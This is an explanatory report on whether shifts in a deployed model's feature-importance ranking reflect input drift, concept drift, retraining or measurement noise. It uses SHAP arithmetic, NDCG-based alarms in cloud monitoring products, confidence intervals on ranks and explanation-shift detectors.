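# Changing Feature-Importance Rankings: Input Drift or a Changed Decision Logic?

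## What can change after a model is deployed, and how is feature importance measured?

A machine-learning model uses inputs, called features, to make predictions. A feature-importance ranking orders those features by how much they contribute to the predictions, and teams that run a model in production often recompute it every month or quarter. For example, a lender's model for scoring loan applicants might have ranked repayment history first and income second since launch. If the two swap places in March, the risk officer will want to know whether the way the model scores applicants has changed.

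It may not. Any of four things could have changed:

- The applicants. An advertising campaign may have brought in more self-employed people, whose incomes vary widely.
- The link between applicants' features and repayment. Interest rates may have risen, so that people on middling incomes who used to repay now default.
- The model. An engineer may have retrained it in February.
- The measurement. An analyst may have pointed the explanation software at a newer comparison dataset, or a software update may have switched the method.

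Several of these changes can happen in the same month, and published work does not always distinguish them. John (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, followed credit models over lending data for 2015 to 2024. In downturns, income and employment status became more important than before, while credit score became less important. John interprets this reordering as "concept drift in model reasoning, not just in input distributions". But John trained a new model for each year on all earlier years, and computed its rankings on that year's applicants. Unemployment among applicants jumped from about 5% to over 15% in the (simulated) recession. Because the model and the applicants changed together, we cannot tell from the reordering alone which of them was responsible.

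The applicants can also change without disturbing the ranking. *CredWise* (2026), another credit-risk study, used the population stability index, a common measure of how far a distribution has moved. The index reached 0.33 for one feature by 2018, and John treats anything above 0.25 as meaningful drift. Yet the importance rankings for 2017 and 2018 had a rank correlation of 0.996, where 1 means identical order.

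### The data and the model

Some notation helps here. Write X for an applicant's features and Y for what actually happens, in this case whether the applicant repays. The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of features and outcome turns up. It splits into two parts:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

**Input drift** is a change in P(X), which describes who applies. **Concept drift** is a change in P(Y|X), the chance that an applicant with given features will repay. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give two examples. For a weather model trained on autumn data, input drift occurs when winter data arrive, provided the same conditions still lead to the same weather. For a model that predicts illness from symptoms, concept drift occurs when a new strain changes which illness those symptoms indicate.

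That equation does not include the model. The model is a function f that takes features and returns a score, and a change in f is a **rule change**. Retraining, fine-tuning, or editing the code can cause one. If nobody alters f during the period in question, the model is frozen, even if the world changes.

*Explaining Drift using Shapley Values* (Edakunni, Tekriwal and Jain, 2024) gives a toy example of concept drift in which the model's decision rule doesn't change. The model f predicts "yes" only when three yes-or-no features are all "yes". At first the true labels follow the same rule, so the error rate is zero. Later, a "yes" on any one of the three features is enough to make the true label "yes". The error rate rises to 0.75, although f still returns the same output for every input.

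Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2022), in *Agnostic Explanation of Model Change based on Feature Importance*, distinguish a semantic change, which alters the function from inputs to outputs, from a syntactic one, which alters only how the model represents that function. For example, a decision tree can have all its branches rearranged and still return the same answer for every input. Only a semantic change is a change in f, and therefore a rule change. Some people use "decision logic" to mean a model's internal workings or the reasons behind a decision, but this report uses it to mean only the function f until it examines the phrase itself.

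Authors largely agree on the equation but not on what to call the kinds of drift. Edakunni and colleagues list seven names for the two kinds, and *Passive learning to address nonstationarity in virtual flow metering applications* (2022) adds "output drift" for a change in P(Y|X). The most troublesome term is "concept drift". Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, define it as any change in P(X,Y), and so do Khan and Sadaoui. According to Bayram and colleagues, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, had tried to make "dataset shift" the umbrella term and concept drift one type of it. The proposal did not settle the terminology, as *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) gives "dataset shift" as a name for a change in P(X) alone.

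| What changes | Term | Rival names |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies, P(X) | Input drift | Virtual drift, temporary drift, sampling shift, feature change (Edakunni and colleagues); covariate drift (Khan and Sadaoui); dataset shift (*Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*) |
| How features relate to outcomes, P(Y given X) | Concept drift | Real drift, concept shift, conditional change (Edakunni and colleagues); actual or true drift (Khan and Sadaoui); output drift (*Passive learning to address nonstationarity in virtual flow metering applications*) |
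| Either or both, P(X,Y) | No single term | Concept drift (Bayram and colleagues); dataset shift (Moreno-Torres and colleagues) |

An alert labelled "concept drift" may therefore refer to nothing more than a new mix of applicants.

Bayram and colleagues point out that the two kinds of drift often occur together, and outcomes alone are not enough to distinguish them. The flow-metering study illustrates this with a straight line, y = ax + b, where y can change because x has changed or because a or b has. Similarly, a lender whose default rate rises can tell that P(X,Y) has changed, but not which part of it.

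### Attributing one prediction

A feature-importance ranking is built from individual predictions. For each applicant, a feature attribution assigns every feature a number that represents how much it contributed to that applicant's score. The most common way to compute these numbers comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide a surplus fairly among players who had produced it together. Suppose the players join one at a time, and each is credited with the increase in the total when they join. That increase depends on who has already joined, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order.

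Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this idea to a wide range of models under the name SHAP, which is also the name of the usual software. The players are now the features, and to join is to be revealed. The calculation needs a value v(S), the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. But f cannot run on half an applicant. In the interventional version, the software keeps the applicant's own values for the features in S, copies the rest from a row of reference data, runs the model, and averages the result over all the reference rows. (The conditional version fills in the hidden features with values that fit the known ones.) With d features in total, the attribution of feature j is

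φ_j = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves j out. The right-hand bracket is the gain from revealing j. The left-hand bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

Suppose a model scores applicants on only two features, high income and a clean repayment history. It gives 40 points to an applicant with neither, 50 for high income alone, 60 for a clean history alone, and 90 for both. The reference data contain the four types in equal numbers, so the average score is 60. An applicant with both features therefore scores 30 points above average.

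Revealing income first raises the expected score from 60 to 70, the average of 90 and 50. Revealing history then raises it to 90, so income contributes 10 points and history 20. Revealing history first raises the expected score from 60 to 75, and revealing income then raises it to 90, so each feature contributes 15. Averaged over the two orders, income contributes 12.5 points and history 17.5.

Those attributions sum to 30, which is the applicant's score of 90 minus the average score of 60. This is no accident. In every order the gains lead step by step from the average prediction to the applicant's own, so their averages must cover the same distance. In general, as *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) sets out for the interventional version,

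f(x) = φ_1 + … + φ_d + average prediction over the reference data

An attribution therefore always compares a score with the average of some reference group. Here, it explains only the 30-point difference between this applicant's score of 90 and the group's average of 60.

The Shapley value has a strong claim to be the right way to divide the difference. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists four properties that only the Shapley value satisfies together. One is the sum property just described, and another gives zero to any feature that never alters the model's output. But the Shapley value is unique only for a given v, and v has to be chosen. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this as often the most consequential modelling choice in the procedure. With 20 features, the formula runs over more than half a million sets for each attribution,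 so software frequently estimates the sum by sampling. Sampling noise may cause a little of the movement in a ranking, and it belongs under measurement in the earlier list of four.

### From attributions to a ranking

To rank features for the whole portfolio, the lender computes attributions for many applicants and combines them. Here are all four types from the example:

| Applicant | Score | Income | Repayment history |
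|---|---|---|---|
| High income, clean history | 90 | +12.5 | +17.5 |
| High income, poor history | 50 | +7.5 | −17.5 |
| Low income, clean history | 60 | −12.5 | +12.5 |
| Low income, poor history | 40 | −7.5 | −12.5 |
| Mean absolute attribution | | 10 | 15 |

The values are usually averaged without their signs, because otherwise the positives and negatives cancel and both columns come to zero. With the four types equally common, repayment history scores 15 and income 10, so repayment history ranks first. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) uses this average for its global importance charts, and John's yearly rankings use it too. The average can hide how much a feature matters for particular people. In that paper's mortality data, features with low global importance were still among the most important for some people.

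Nothing in the calculation refers to whether anyone repaid. It uses the applicants, the reference data and f. **Permutation importance**, the other measure that monitoring teams commonly meet, is different in this respect. To compute it for income, shuffle the income column so that each applicant receives someone else's income, run the model again, and see how much worse its predictions become. Muschalik and colleagues write it as

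permutation importance of j = average of [ |f(x̃_i) − y_i| − |f(x_i) − y_i| ]

where x_i holds the features of applicant i, x̃_i is the same applicant with feature j shuffled, and y_i is the true outcome. If the average error is 6 points on the original data and 14 after the shuffle, income has an importance of 8. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) likewise treats importance as the predictive power that a feature contributes, which is a different matter from how far the feature moves the output.

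Permutation importance requires the outcome y_i, which a lender may not know for years. Someone who takes out a three-year loan in March may default in year two. The dashboard can show mean absolute attributions for March's applicants in March, but the lender can't compute permutation importance from their actual repayment until the loans have ended.

### The linear case

For linear models the Shapley formula collapses into something a person can work out by hand. Let

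f(x) = b_0 + b_1 x_1 + … + b_d x_d

and let m_j be the mean of feature j in the reference data. In the interventional version, a known feature k contributes b_k x_k to v(S). A hidden one contributes b_k m_k, because the average of a linear function is the function of the averages. Revealing feature j therefore swaps b_j m_j for b_j x_j and leaves every other term alone. The gain is b_j(x_j − m_j), whatever else is already known. All orders give the same number, and so does their average:

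φ_j = b_j (x_j − m_j)

Lundberg and Lee give this result assuming that the features are independent. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, note that interventional values take the same form, so the formula still holds here when features are correlated. Lundberg and Lee's paper prints the constant as the intercept alone, but for the attributions to sum correctly, it has to be the average prediction, b_0 + b_1 m_1 + … + b_d m_d. Setting feature j to its reference mean changes the score by exactly the amount of its attribution.

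Suppose the lender's linear model starts with a score of 20 and adds 0.5 for each thousand of income and 2 for each on-time payment in the past two years. The reference means are 40 thousand for income and 18 for on-time payments. An applicant with an income of 60 thousand and 15 on-time payments gets +10 for income and −6 for repayment history. These add up to +4, the difference between the applicant's score of 80 and the average of 76.

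For the ranking, take the absolute value and average over the applicants examined. The coefficient is the same for everyone, so it comes out in front:

importance of j = |b_j| × average of |x_j − m_j|

When m_j is the feature's mean over those same applicants, the second factor is the feature's mean absolute deviation, the average distance of its values from their mean. If m_j comes from other data, such as last year's applicants, the factor is the average distance from that mean instead. With a mean absolute deviation of 12 thousand for income and 4 payments for repayment history, the importances are 0.5 × 12 = 6 and 2 × 4 = 8, so repayment history ranks first. The 0.5 and 2 are part of f, while the 12 and 4 depend on who applied.

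## How does a monitoring system turn a ranking into an alarm?

A lender whose model has two features can easily see that income has overtaken repayment history. With 50 features and a new ranking every day, the lender needs a rule for how much reordering a person should review. Monitoring products score the reordering and raise an alert when the score crosses a threshold. Amazon publishes the whole calculation for SageMaker, its platform for building and running machine-learning models. SageMaker Clarify computes the SHAP attributions, and SageMaker Model Monitor repeats the calculation on a schedule and raises the alert.

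### From two rankings to one score

Clarify computes each feature's importance on the training data and ranks the features. Later it does the same for the live model's inputs. Model Monitor then compares the two rankings using normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) and raises an alert if the score is below 0.90.

NDCG comes from the evaluation of search engines, where a results page scores higher for putting the most relevant pages near the top. Here features take the place of pages, and importance on the training data takes the place of relevance. Write a(f) for the training importance of feature f, and f′_i for the feature in position i of the live ranking. Then

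DCG = sum over positions i of a(f′_i) / log₂(i + 1)

The divisor grows with i, so a feature counts for less the lower it ranks. The ideal value, iDCG, is the same sum with the features in their training order, which gives the largest possible sum. NDCG is DCG divided by iDCG and equals 1 when the order has not changed.

The Amazon Web Services documentation page *Feature attribution drift for models in production* describes a hypothetical college admissions model. On the training data, the feature importances are 0.70 for SAT score, 0.50 for grade point average (GPA) and 0.05 for class rank. On the live data, they are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, which reverses the ranking.

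| Position | Divisor | Training order | Contribution | Live order | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | SAT score | 0.70 / 1 = 0.700 | Class rank | 0.05 / 1 = 0.050 |
| 2 | 1.585 | GPA | 0.50 / 1.585 = 0.315 | GPA | 0.50 / 1.585 = 0.315 |
| 3 | 2 | Class rank | 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 | SAT score | 0.70 / 2 = 0.350 |
| Sum | | | 1.040 | | 0.715 |

NDCG is 0.715 / 1.040 = 0.69, well below 0.90, and the system raises an alert.

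Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* that they wanted a score that responds to the size of the attributions as well as to how many places each feature has moved. If two features each fall by the same number of places, the one that mattered more in training should count for more. Swapping two features lowers DCG by the gap between their training importances multiplied by the difference between the weights of their two positions. Shuffling the unimportant features at the bottom of a long list therefore barely lowers DCG.

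### What the score misses

Suppose only the SAT score and GPA change places. Their importance values differ by 0.20 and the weights of the first two positions are 1 and 0.631, so DCG falls by 0.074. NDCG is then 0.93, which triggers no alert even though a different feature is now the most important. Swapping GPA with class rank gives an NDCG of 0.94, which also triggers no alert. The other three possible reorderings give 0.85, 0.71 and 0.69, and each would trigger one.

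The alarm would also have missed the swap that worried the lender's risk officer. In the linear example, repayment history had an importance of 8 and income 6. If they trade places, NDCG is 0.94, which is above the 0.90 threshold. With only two features, a swap brings NDCG below 0.90 only if the leading feature was at least 1.6 times as important as the other in training.

NDCG uses the live attributions only to rank the features. Live values of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.35 would have given the same 0.69 as 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, because they put the features in the same order. The SAT score could also fall from 0.70 to 0.21 and GPA from 0.50 to 0.20, with class rank still at 0.05, and NDCG would stay at a perfect 1 because the order would not change.

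If importance is a mean absolute attribution, it also omits the sign of a feature's effect. Suppose an engineer retrains the lender's model and the coefficient on income changes from +0.5 to −0.5. Higher earners now lose points instead of gaining them. Income's importance is still 6 because the formula uses |b_j|, and NDCG is again 1.

An alert contains little information about its cause. According to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*, the system computes one score for each label (an output that the model predicts) and logs a violation with no field for a feature. One of the sample messages reads "Feature attribution drift 0.7639720923277322 exceeds threshold 0.9", even though the alarm goes off when the score is below 0.9. An engineer has to open the separate analysis file to find out which feature moved.

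### One comparison per feature

Vertex AI, Google Cloud's machine-learning platform, monitors each feature separately. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* defines training-serving skew as a difference between a feature's attributions in production and in the training data, and prediction drift as a change in its production attributions over time. Vertex AI detects both by comparing attributions with a baseline and does not use the order of the features.

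Google could have measured the distance between the two full distributions of attributions. Taly and Sato (2021), in *Monitoring feature attributions*, mention that option but describe a simpler choice, which is to compare the average absolute attribution. For the college example, this would give differences of 0.60 for the SAT score, 0.30 for GPA and 0.65 for class rank, and an alert could name each feature that crossed its threshold. The fall in SAT score from 0.70 to 0.21, which NDCG missed, would show up as a difference of 0.49. (Researchers have since built detectors of explanation shift that do compare whole distributions.)

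The right threshold for attribution scores is less obvious. The default of 0.3 in Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* is for input drift, measured as the statistical distance between an input feature's distribution and its baseline. Google Cloud's programming interface has a separate setting for attribution scores. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Set up model monitoring* uses a threshold of 0.0003 for attributions and 0.1 for input drift.

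Attributions are in the units of the prediction, so no single threshold for a change in attribution would work for every model. A difference of 0.3 is very large for a model that outputs a probability between 0 and 1, but trivial for the lender's model, whose average score is 76 points. NDCG has no units because it is divided by iDCG, so Amazon can set a threshold of 0.90 for every model.

AWS closed Model Monitor and Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using both, but AWS plans no new features. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends a set of open-source monitoring solutions instead. For attribution drift, AWS's *Clarify availability change* suggests running the SHAP library on a schedule and sending the results to the customer's own alerting system. New customers must therefore choose their own score and threshold.

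Google still offers attribution monitoring on Vertex AI, which Collibra's *Integrated Google Vertex AI data* lists under its new name, Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The first version of the monitoring product is generally available, and Google maintains it "as is". The second version, which also covers attributions, is still in preview. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* still lists NDCG as the metric for feature attribution drift. That metric is also in preview and requires the training data as the baseline.

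### What people take the alarm to mean

AWS says that attribution drift "might be caused by a change in the live data distribution" and warrants a closer look at how the model behaves on those data. Nigenda and colleagues describe it as a feature becoming influential in the prediction process when it was not before, or the reverse. They also treat it as a possible early sign of falling accuracy, which is useful because detecting it does not require true outcomes.

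According to Google Cloud, a shift in a key feature's attribution often means that the feature itself has changed, which may affect the accuracy of predictions. The common causes it lists are all upstream of the monitored model: new data sources, changes in logging or data format, a different mix of users, and updates to another model that produces the feature.

Some practitioners attribute the change to the model instead. Basu, in *Right Predictions, Wrong Reasons*, the abstract of a talk for the PyData London conference in June 2026, writes that models in production can keep making correct predictions but "silently alter the reasoning behind those predictions". He proposes tracking the distributions of SHAP attributions over time, alongside feature drift. *Monitoring Explainability Drift*, a lesson in an online course, calls a significant change in the ranking or size of importances "a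 strong indicator that the model's reasoning has shifted". Barking Iguana's *How to Tell Which Kind of Model Drift You Have* says Amazon's monitor watches for shifts in "which features the model is relying on", which could mean a change in either the inputs or the model's decision logic.

An engineer who follows Google's reading checks the data pipeline first, while one who follows the course's reading checks the model. Taly and Sato recount an incident at Google that shows why the difference matters. In October 2019 Claudiu Gruia, an engineer working on models that recommend content to billions of users, got an alert that one feature had lost importance. The model's accuracy had also dropped sharply. After he retrained the model, two other features gained importance in place of the first, and the model's quality recovered. The original cause turned out to be an infrastructure migration that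 left the feature missing for many examples.

The importances moved twice in one incident, first because the inputs changed and then because a new model replaced the old one. The two other features rose because of what the new model had learned. A dashboard that showed only the importances would have recorded both changes as attribution drift.

Monitoring attributions also can't always give early warning of a drop in accuracy, as a counterexample from Taly and Sato shows. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is "yes", but the model uses only the first feature. The second feature is always "no" in the training data, where the model is always right, and always "yes" in production, where the model is always wrong. The first feature is "yes" half the time in both datasets, so its attributions don't change, and the second feature's attribution is always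 zero. The attribution monitor therefore raises no alarm when accuracy falls from 100% to zero.

### How far a ranking moves by chance

The ranking can change even if the applicant population, the model and the method stay the same, because an importance is an average over the applicants in one batch, and another batch would give a slightly different average. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, show this with a single trained model and a public dataset on bike sharing. They drew 1,000 samples of 50 observations and ranked the features in each by mean absolute SHAP value. One order appeared in 69.4% of the samples and another in 29.1%; the two orders differed in where they placed the month and the working-day indicator. If a team monitored this model in windows of 50 observations, two successive windows would give different rankings about 43% of the time.

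The risk of ranking two features in the wrong order depends on how close their importances are and how many applicants are in the window. Suppose two of a lender's features have true importances of 8 and 7.5 points, and the difference between their absolute attributions has a standard deviation of 6 points across applicants. The average difference over n applicants then has a standard error of 6/√n. With 100 applicants that is 0.6, larger than the true gap of 0.5, and the two features come out in the wrong order about 20% of the time. This falls to about 5% with 400 applicants and below 0.1% with 1,600.

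NDCG gives some protection against noise, because swapping two features that nearly tied in training barely lowers the score. The protection fails when the features nearly tie only in the live data. Suppose the college model's training importances were 0.90, 0.50 and 0.05, and the first two features are now about equal on live data. Sampling noise then decides which of them ranks first. One order gives an NDCG of 1 and the other gives 0.88, so the alarm could go off on Monday, clear on Tuesday and return on Wednesday although nothing had changed.

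Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. Model Monitor can run every hour. If each run independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, a team would have a 21% chance of at least one on any given day and could expect about 88 in a year. Microsoft advises teams to set thresholds with people who know the model, to avoid alert fatigue. For input drift, Google Cloud notes that a longer window can prevent alerts caused only by low sample counts.

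Amazon's system allows for sampling error in some of its other metrics. Nigenda and colleagues describe resampling the data to estimate how uncertain a fairness metric is, and the system sends a regression-error alert only if the error exceeds its threshold by more than one standard deviation. They describe no such margin for attribution drift, which triggers an alert when NDCG drops below 0.9.

Neuhof and Benjamini offer a way to put error bars on the ranks themselves. Their method works as follows:

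1. Take the absolute attributions of every feature for every applicant in the batch.
2. For each pair of features, test whether one has a higher average than the other. The test is a paired t-test, which compares the two features applicant by applicant.
3. Tighten the standard of evidence to allow for the number of tests, for example with Holm's procedure, a standard correction.
4. For each feature, count how many others are demonstrably more important and how many are demonstrably less important.

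With rank 1 as the most important, a feature's best possible rank is one plus the number of features the test finds more important. Its worst possible rank is the total number of features minus the number the test finds less important. Suppose a model has five features, and the test finds repayment history more important than three of the others but cannot separate it from income. Its interval is then ranks 1 to 2. At the 95% level, there is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true ranks at once. A feature's true rank is the one an unlimited sample would give for the same model and method. Neuhof and Benjamini found that a simpler approach, which resamples the data and records how often each rank comes up, does not reliably cover the true ranks.

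The correction requires much more data. With 20 features there are 190 pairs and 380 one-sided tests, so at its strictest step Holm's procedure requires a p-value below 0.00013 instead of 0.05. For the two features with importances of 8 and 7.5, that raises the number of applicants needed from roughly 390 to roughly 1,900. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) accepts that the intervals are valid but argues that the corrections drastically reduce the chance of detecting a real difference. The alternatives it reviews also have drawbacks. For example, a sampling algorithm by Kariyappa and colleagues (2024) for finding the most important features guarantees only an approximate answer, so it may include a wrong feature if its importance is close enough to that of the right ones.

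The lender needs the correction even if it tests only the two features that swapped. It noticed those two because they swapped, and among 190 pairs, some nearly tied pair will often swap by chance. Simultaneous intervals remain valid however the lender picks the pair. If the risk officer had named income and repayment history before seeing March's ranking, an ordinary test of that one pair would have been enough.

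## Can the ranking change while the model stays the same?

Suppose income has overtaken repayment history in the ranking, even after the lender allows for sampling error. This can happen with the same model and explanation method, because each feature's importance is an average over the current applicants. Their values on one feature may have become more spread out, or more of them may now fall under a different part of the model's rule.

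### More spread in one feature

Let the model be f = 2x_1 + x_2. A feature's importance in a linear model is the size of its coefficient times its mean absolute deviation, so the same coefficients can produce either order:

| Feature | Coefficient | Old deviation | Old importance | New deviation | New importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| x_2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

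x_1 ranks first in the first period, and x_2 ranks first in the second. But an applicant with x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 1 scores 3 in both periods, and raising x_1 by one still adds 2 points. Under Amazon's formula, the swap gives an NDCG of 0.86, which triggers the alarm even though every possible applicant would get the same score as before.

The order flips once the deviation of x_2 is more than twice that of x_1, because the coefficient of x_1 is twice as large. In the lender's linear model, the coefficients are 0.5 for income and 2 for on-time payments, so income ranks higher when its deviation is more than four times that of on-time payments. Income's deviation was three times as large, at 12 thousand against 4 payments. If an influx of self-employed applicants raises it to 18 thousand, the importances become 9 for income and 8 for on-time payments. If every applicant had the same income, its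 importance would be zero whatever its coefficient.

This kind of false alarm is easy to detect in a linear model. Dividing each importance by the feature's mean absolute deviation gives the absolute value of its coefficient, which is 2 for x_1 and 1 for x_2 in both periods. The reordering still reflects a real change in the applicants, since x_2 now accounts for more of the differences between their scores.

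### More applicants in one branch

Many models use different formulas for different people. Suppose the lender's model sets the score equal to repayment history for applicants with a credit file and to income for those without one. Both features are +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of each other and of whether the applicant has a file. The linear formula no longer applies, so let the model's reliance on a feature be the average size of the change in the output when that feature is redrawn at random.

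For an applicant with a file, redrawing repayment history flips it half the time, and each flip moves the score by 2, so the average change is 1. Redrawing income does not change the score. For an applicant without a file, the effects of the two features are swapped. The reliance on each feature is therefore the share of applicants whose score depends on it.

If 80% of applicants have a file, reliance is 0.8 on repayment history and 0.2 on income. If the share falls to 20%, perhaps because the lender has started advertising to recent immigrants, reliance is 0.2 on repayment history and 0.8 on income. Mean absolute Shapley values give the same figures, provided that the lender updates the reference data along with the applicants. (With the old reference data the two features would tie at 0.5.)

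This reordering differs from the one caused by spread, because in the linear model an extra unit of x_1 added 2 points for everyone, both before and after. Here a higher income used to help one applicant in five and now helps four in five, which the lender would surely want to know. The function f has not changed, but whether this counts as a new decision logic depends on how we define that phrase.

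Splitting the applicants by branch would expose the cause, but dividing by the deviations would not, because the spreads of repayment history and income have not changed. In both periods, reliance is 1 on history and 0 on income among applicants with a file, and 0 on history and 1 on income among those without one. But a model made of hundreds of trees has no single obvious branch to split on.

A drift monitor watching only the two features that swapped ranks would find nothing either, because the change is in the share of applicants with a file. Sometimes no individual feature's distribution has changed. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin, 2021) gives an example with the fixed model f = xz + y + z. In both datasets, each input takes the values 1, 2 and 3 once. In the first dataset, the three inputs are equal in every row, and the predictions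 are 3, 8 and 15. The second combines the same values differently, and the predictions are 9, 8 and 6.

The attributions also change, but not enough to alter the order. With each dataset as its own reference, the mean absolute interventional Shapley value falls from 2.11 to 1.89 for z and rises from 1.44 to 1.56 for x, while y stays at 0.67. A slightly larger change in how the inputs combine might have put x ahead of z.

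Shanbhag and colleagues also consider input drift that doesn't change the predictions but "affects how the model reasons". They imagine a face-detection model whose camera slowly rotates on a failing hinge. A robust model still detects faces in the tilted images for a while, so its predictions look normal, but the attributions move to different regions of the image. They suggest that this shift could serve as an early warning. It probably could, but it would indicate a problem with the camera's hinge, since the model is unchanged.

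### Comparing all the attributions

An importance ranking reduces each feature's attributions to one average. Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation Shift*, proposed comparing their full distributions instead. Write S(f, x) for the list of attributions that model f produces for applicant x. Explanation shift occurs when the lists for new data come from a different distribution than the lists for the training data:

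distribution of S(f, x) over new data ≠ distribution of S(f, x) over training data

The same f appears on both sides. If the explanation method and the reference data are also fixed, an applicant's attributions depend only on that applicant's features, so the distribution of attributions can change only if P(X) has changed. Because the ranking is computed from those attributions, a reordering beyond sampling error means that their distribution has changed (explanation shift), and therefore that the inputs have drifted.

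The detector that Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, describe uses a second model to look for the difference:

1. Train the model f and compute its attributions on validation data, which come from the same distribution as the training data but which f has not seen. This guards against differences that are due only to overfitting.
2. Compute the attributions of f on the new data.
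3. Label every old list of attributions 0 and every new one 1.
4. Train a classifier to predict the label from the attributions alone, and test it on lists that it has not seen.

The test score is the AUC, the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen new list as more likely to be new than a randomly chosen old one. If the AUC is about 0.5, the classifier does no better than chance, and there is no sign of explanation shift. If it is clearly higher, the classifier's coefficients show which features' attributions have changed, which gives an engineer more information than Amazon's single score.

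Mougan and colleagues used logistic regression as the classifier, which can miss changes in the attributions. Suppose that in the spread example both features are symmetric around means that do not change. The attributions, and any weighted sum of them, are then symmetric around zero in both periods. Logistic regression sorts applicants by such a sum, so its AUC would be 0.5 even though the two importances have swapped. It would fail on the branching example for the same reason. A decision tree could detect both changes because it can separate large attributions from small ones whatever their sign.

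### Predictions and attributions

Attributions always change when the predictions change, and they can also reflect changes that do not show up in the predictions. Monitoring only the predictions would take less computation, but it could miss those changes.

The first half of this claim follows from the sum property, which is that an applicant's attributions plus the reference average equal the score. If two applicants have different scores, at least one attribution must therefore differ between them. Similarly, for whole datasets, if the attributions had the same distribution in both periods, the scores would too.

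The reverse doesn't hold, because different attributions can have the same total. One applicant may get +10 for income and −6 for repayment history, and another −6 for income and +10 for repayment history. Both score 4 points above the average.

Mougan and colleagues extend this to a whole dataset. Their model is f = x_1 + x_2. In the training data, x_1 is uniform between 0 and 1 and x_2 is uniform between 1 and 2. In the new data, the two ranges are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution in both cases, which runs from 1 to 3 and peaks at 2 because the two variables are independent. The 2023 paper gives this distribution as uniform between 0 and 3. The first author's doctoral thesis, Mougan Navarro (2025), *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, corrects the range but still describes the distribution as uniform.

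With the training data as the reference, the attributions of both features are initially between −0.5 and 0.5. In the new data, the attributions of x_1 are between 0.5 and 1.5, and those of x_2 are between −1.5 and −0.5. A classifier could tell the two periods apart perfectly, yet the mean absolute attribution rises from 0.25 to 1 for both features, so they remain tied. The input drift has shifted every attribution without changing the predictions or the ranking.

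### What the detector finds in data

In their 2022 paper, Mougan and colleagues tested the idea on data with a known shift. They drew 50,000 samples of two uncorrelated, normally distributed features, and another 50,000 in which the features had a correlation of 0.2. The outcome was the product of the two features plus a little noise. They trained a gradient-boosted model (a sum of many small decision trees) on the uncorrelated data, then compared the two sets using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

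| What they compared | p-value for x_1 | p-value for x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| The feature's values | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| The feature's attributions | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵³ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸ |

The features looked unchanged when tested one at a time, but their attributions had clearly changed. We can see why by supposing that the model has learned the product exactly. Each feature's interventional attribution is then half the product, x_1x_2/2. The product averages 0 with no correlation and 0.2 with a correlation of 0.2, so each feature's average attribution rises from 0 to 0.1.

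The p-values are tiny largely because the sample is large, and the methods were not compared on equal terms. A test of the correlation between the two inputs would also have detected the change, since with 50,000 samples a correlation of 0.2 is about 45 standard errors from zero. Mougan and colleagues themselves report in their 2023 comparison that a classifier trained on the raw inputs detects this kind of shift. A ranking would not have helped, because the two features play identical roles in the product and so tie for first place at either correlation.

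Attributions have a clearer advantage when the drift is in a feature the model ignores. Mougan and colleagues added a third feature, unrelated to the outcome, and raised all its values by 1 in the new data. The test on the inputs flagged the change, while the tests on the predictions and the attributions did not. A team that monitors attributions avoids an unnecessary alarm in this case, as long as its model does ignore the feature. If the model had learned a chance pattern in the third feature, that feature would have small attributions, and a test with a large enough sample would detect the shift in them.

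Mougan Navarro's thesis compares the detector with Amazon's ranking score. He increased the correlation between two features step by step and measured how closely each monitoring score followed it, with 1 meaning a perfect straight-line relationship. In a further test, he trained models on census data for White respondents only, then mixed in a growing share of a group absent from the training data. The two right-hand columns show the results of that test for two types of model.

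| Monitoring score | Rising correlation | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation shift detector | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| NDCG of the importance ranking | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Distance between predictions (Wasserstein) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

NDCG did much worse than the detector in all three columns, which Mougan Navarro attributes to NDCG's reliance on rankings. In his charts, the NDCG score was unstable and often levelled off while the share of the new group was still growing. But a plain comparison of the predictions did almost as well as the detector, and for the new group the simple test on the inputs did slightly better than the detector. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on the ranking, but weaker evidence that a team needs attributions just to detect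 that something has changed.

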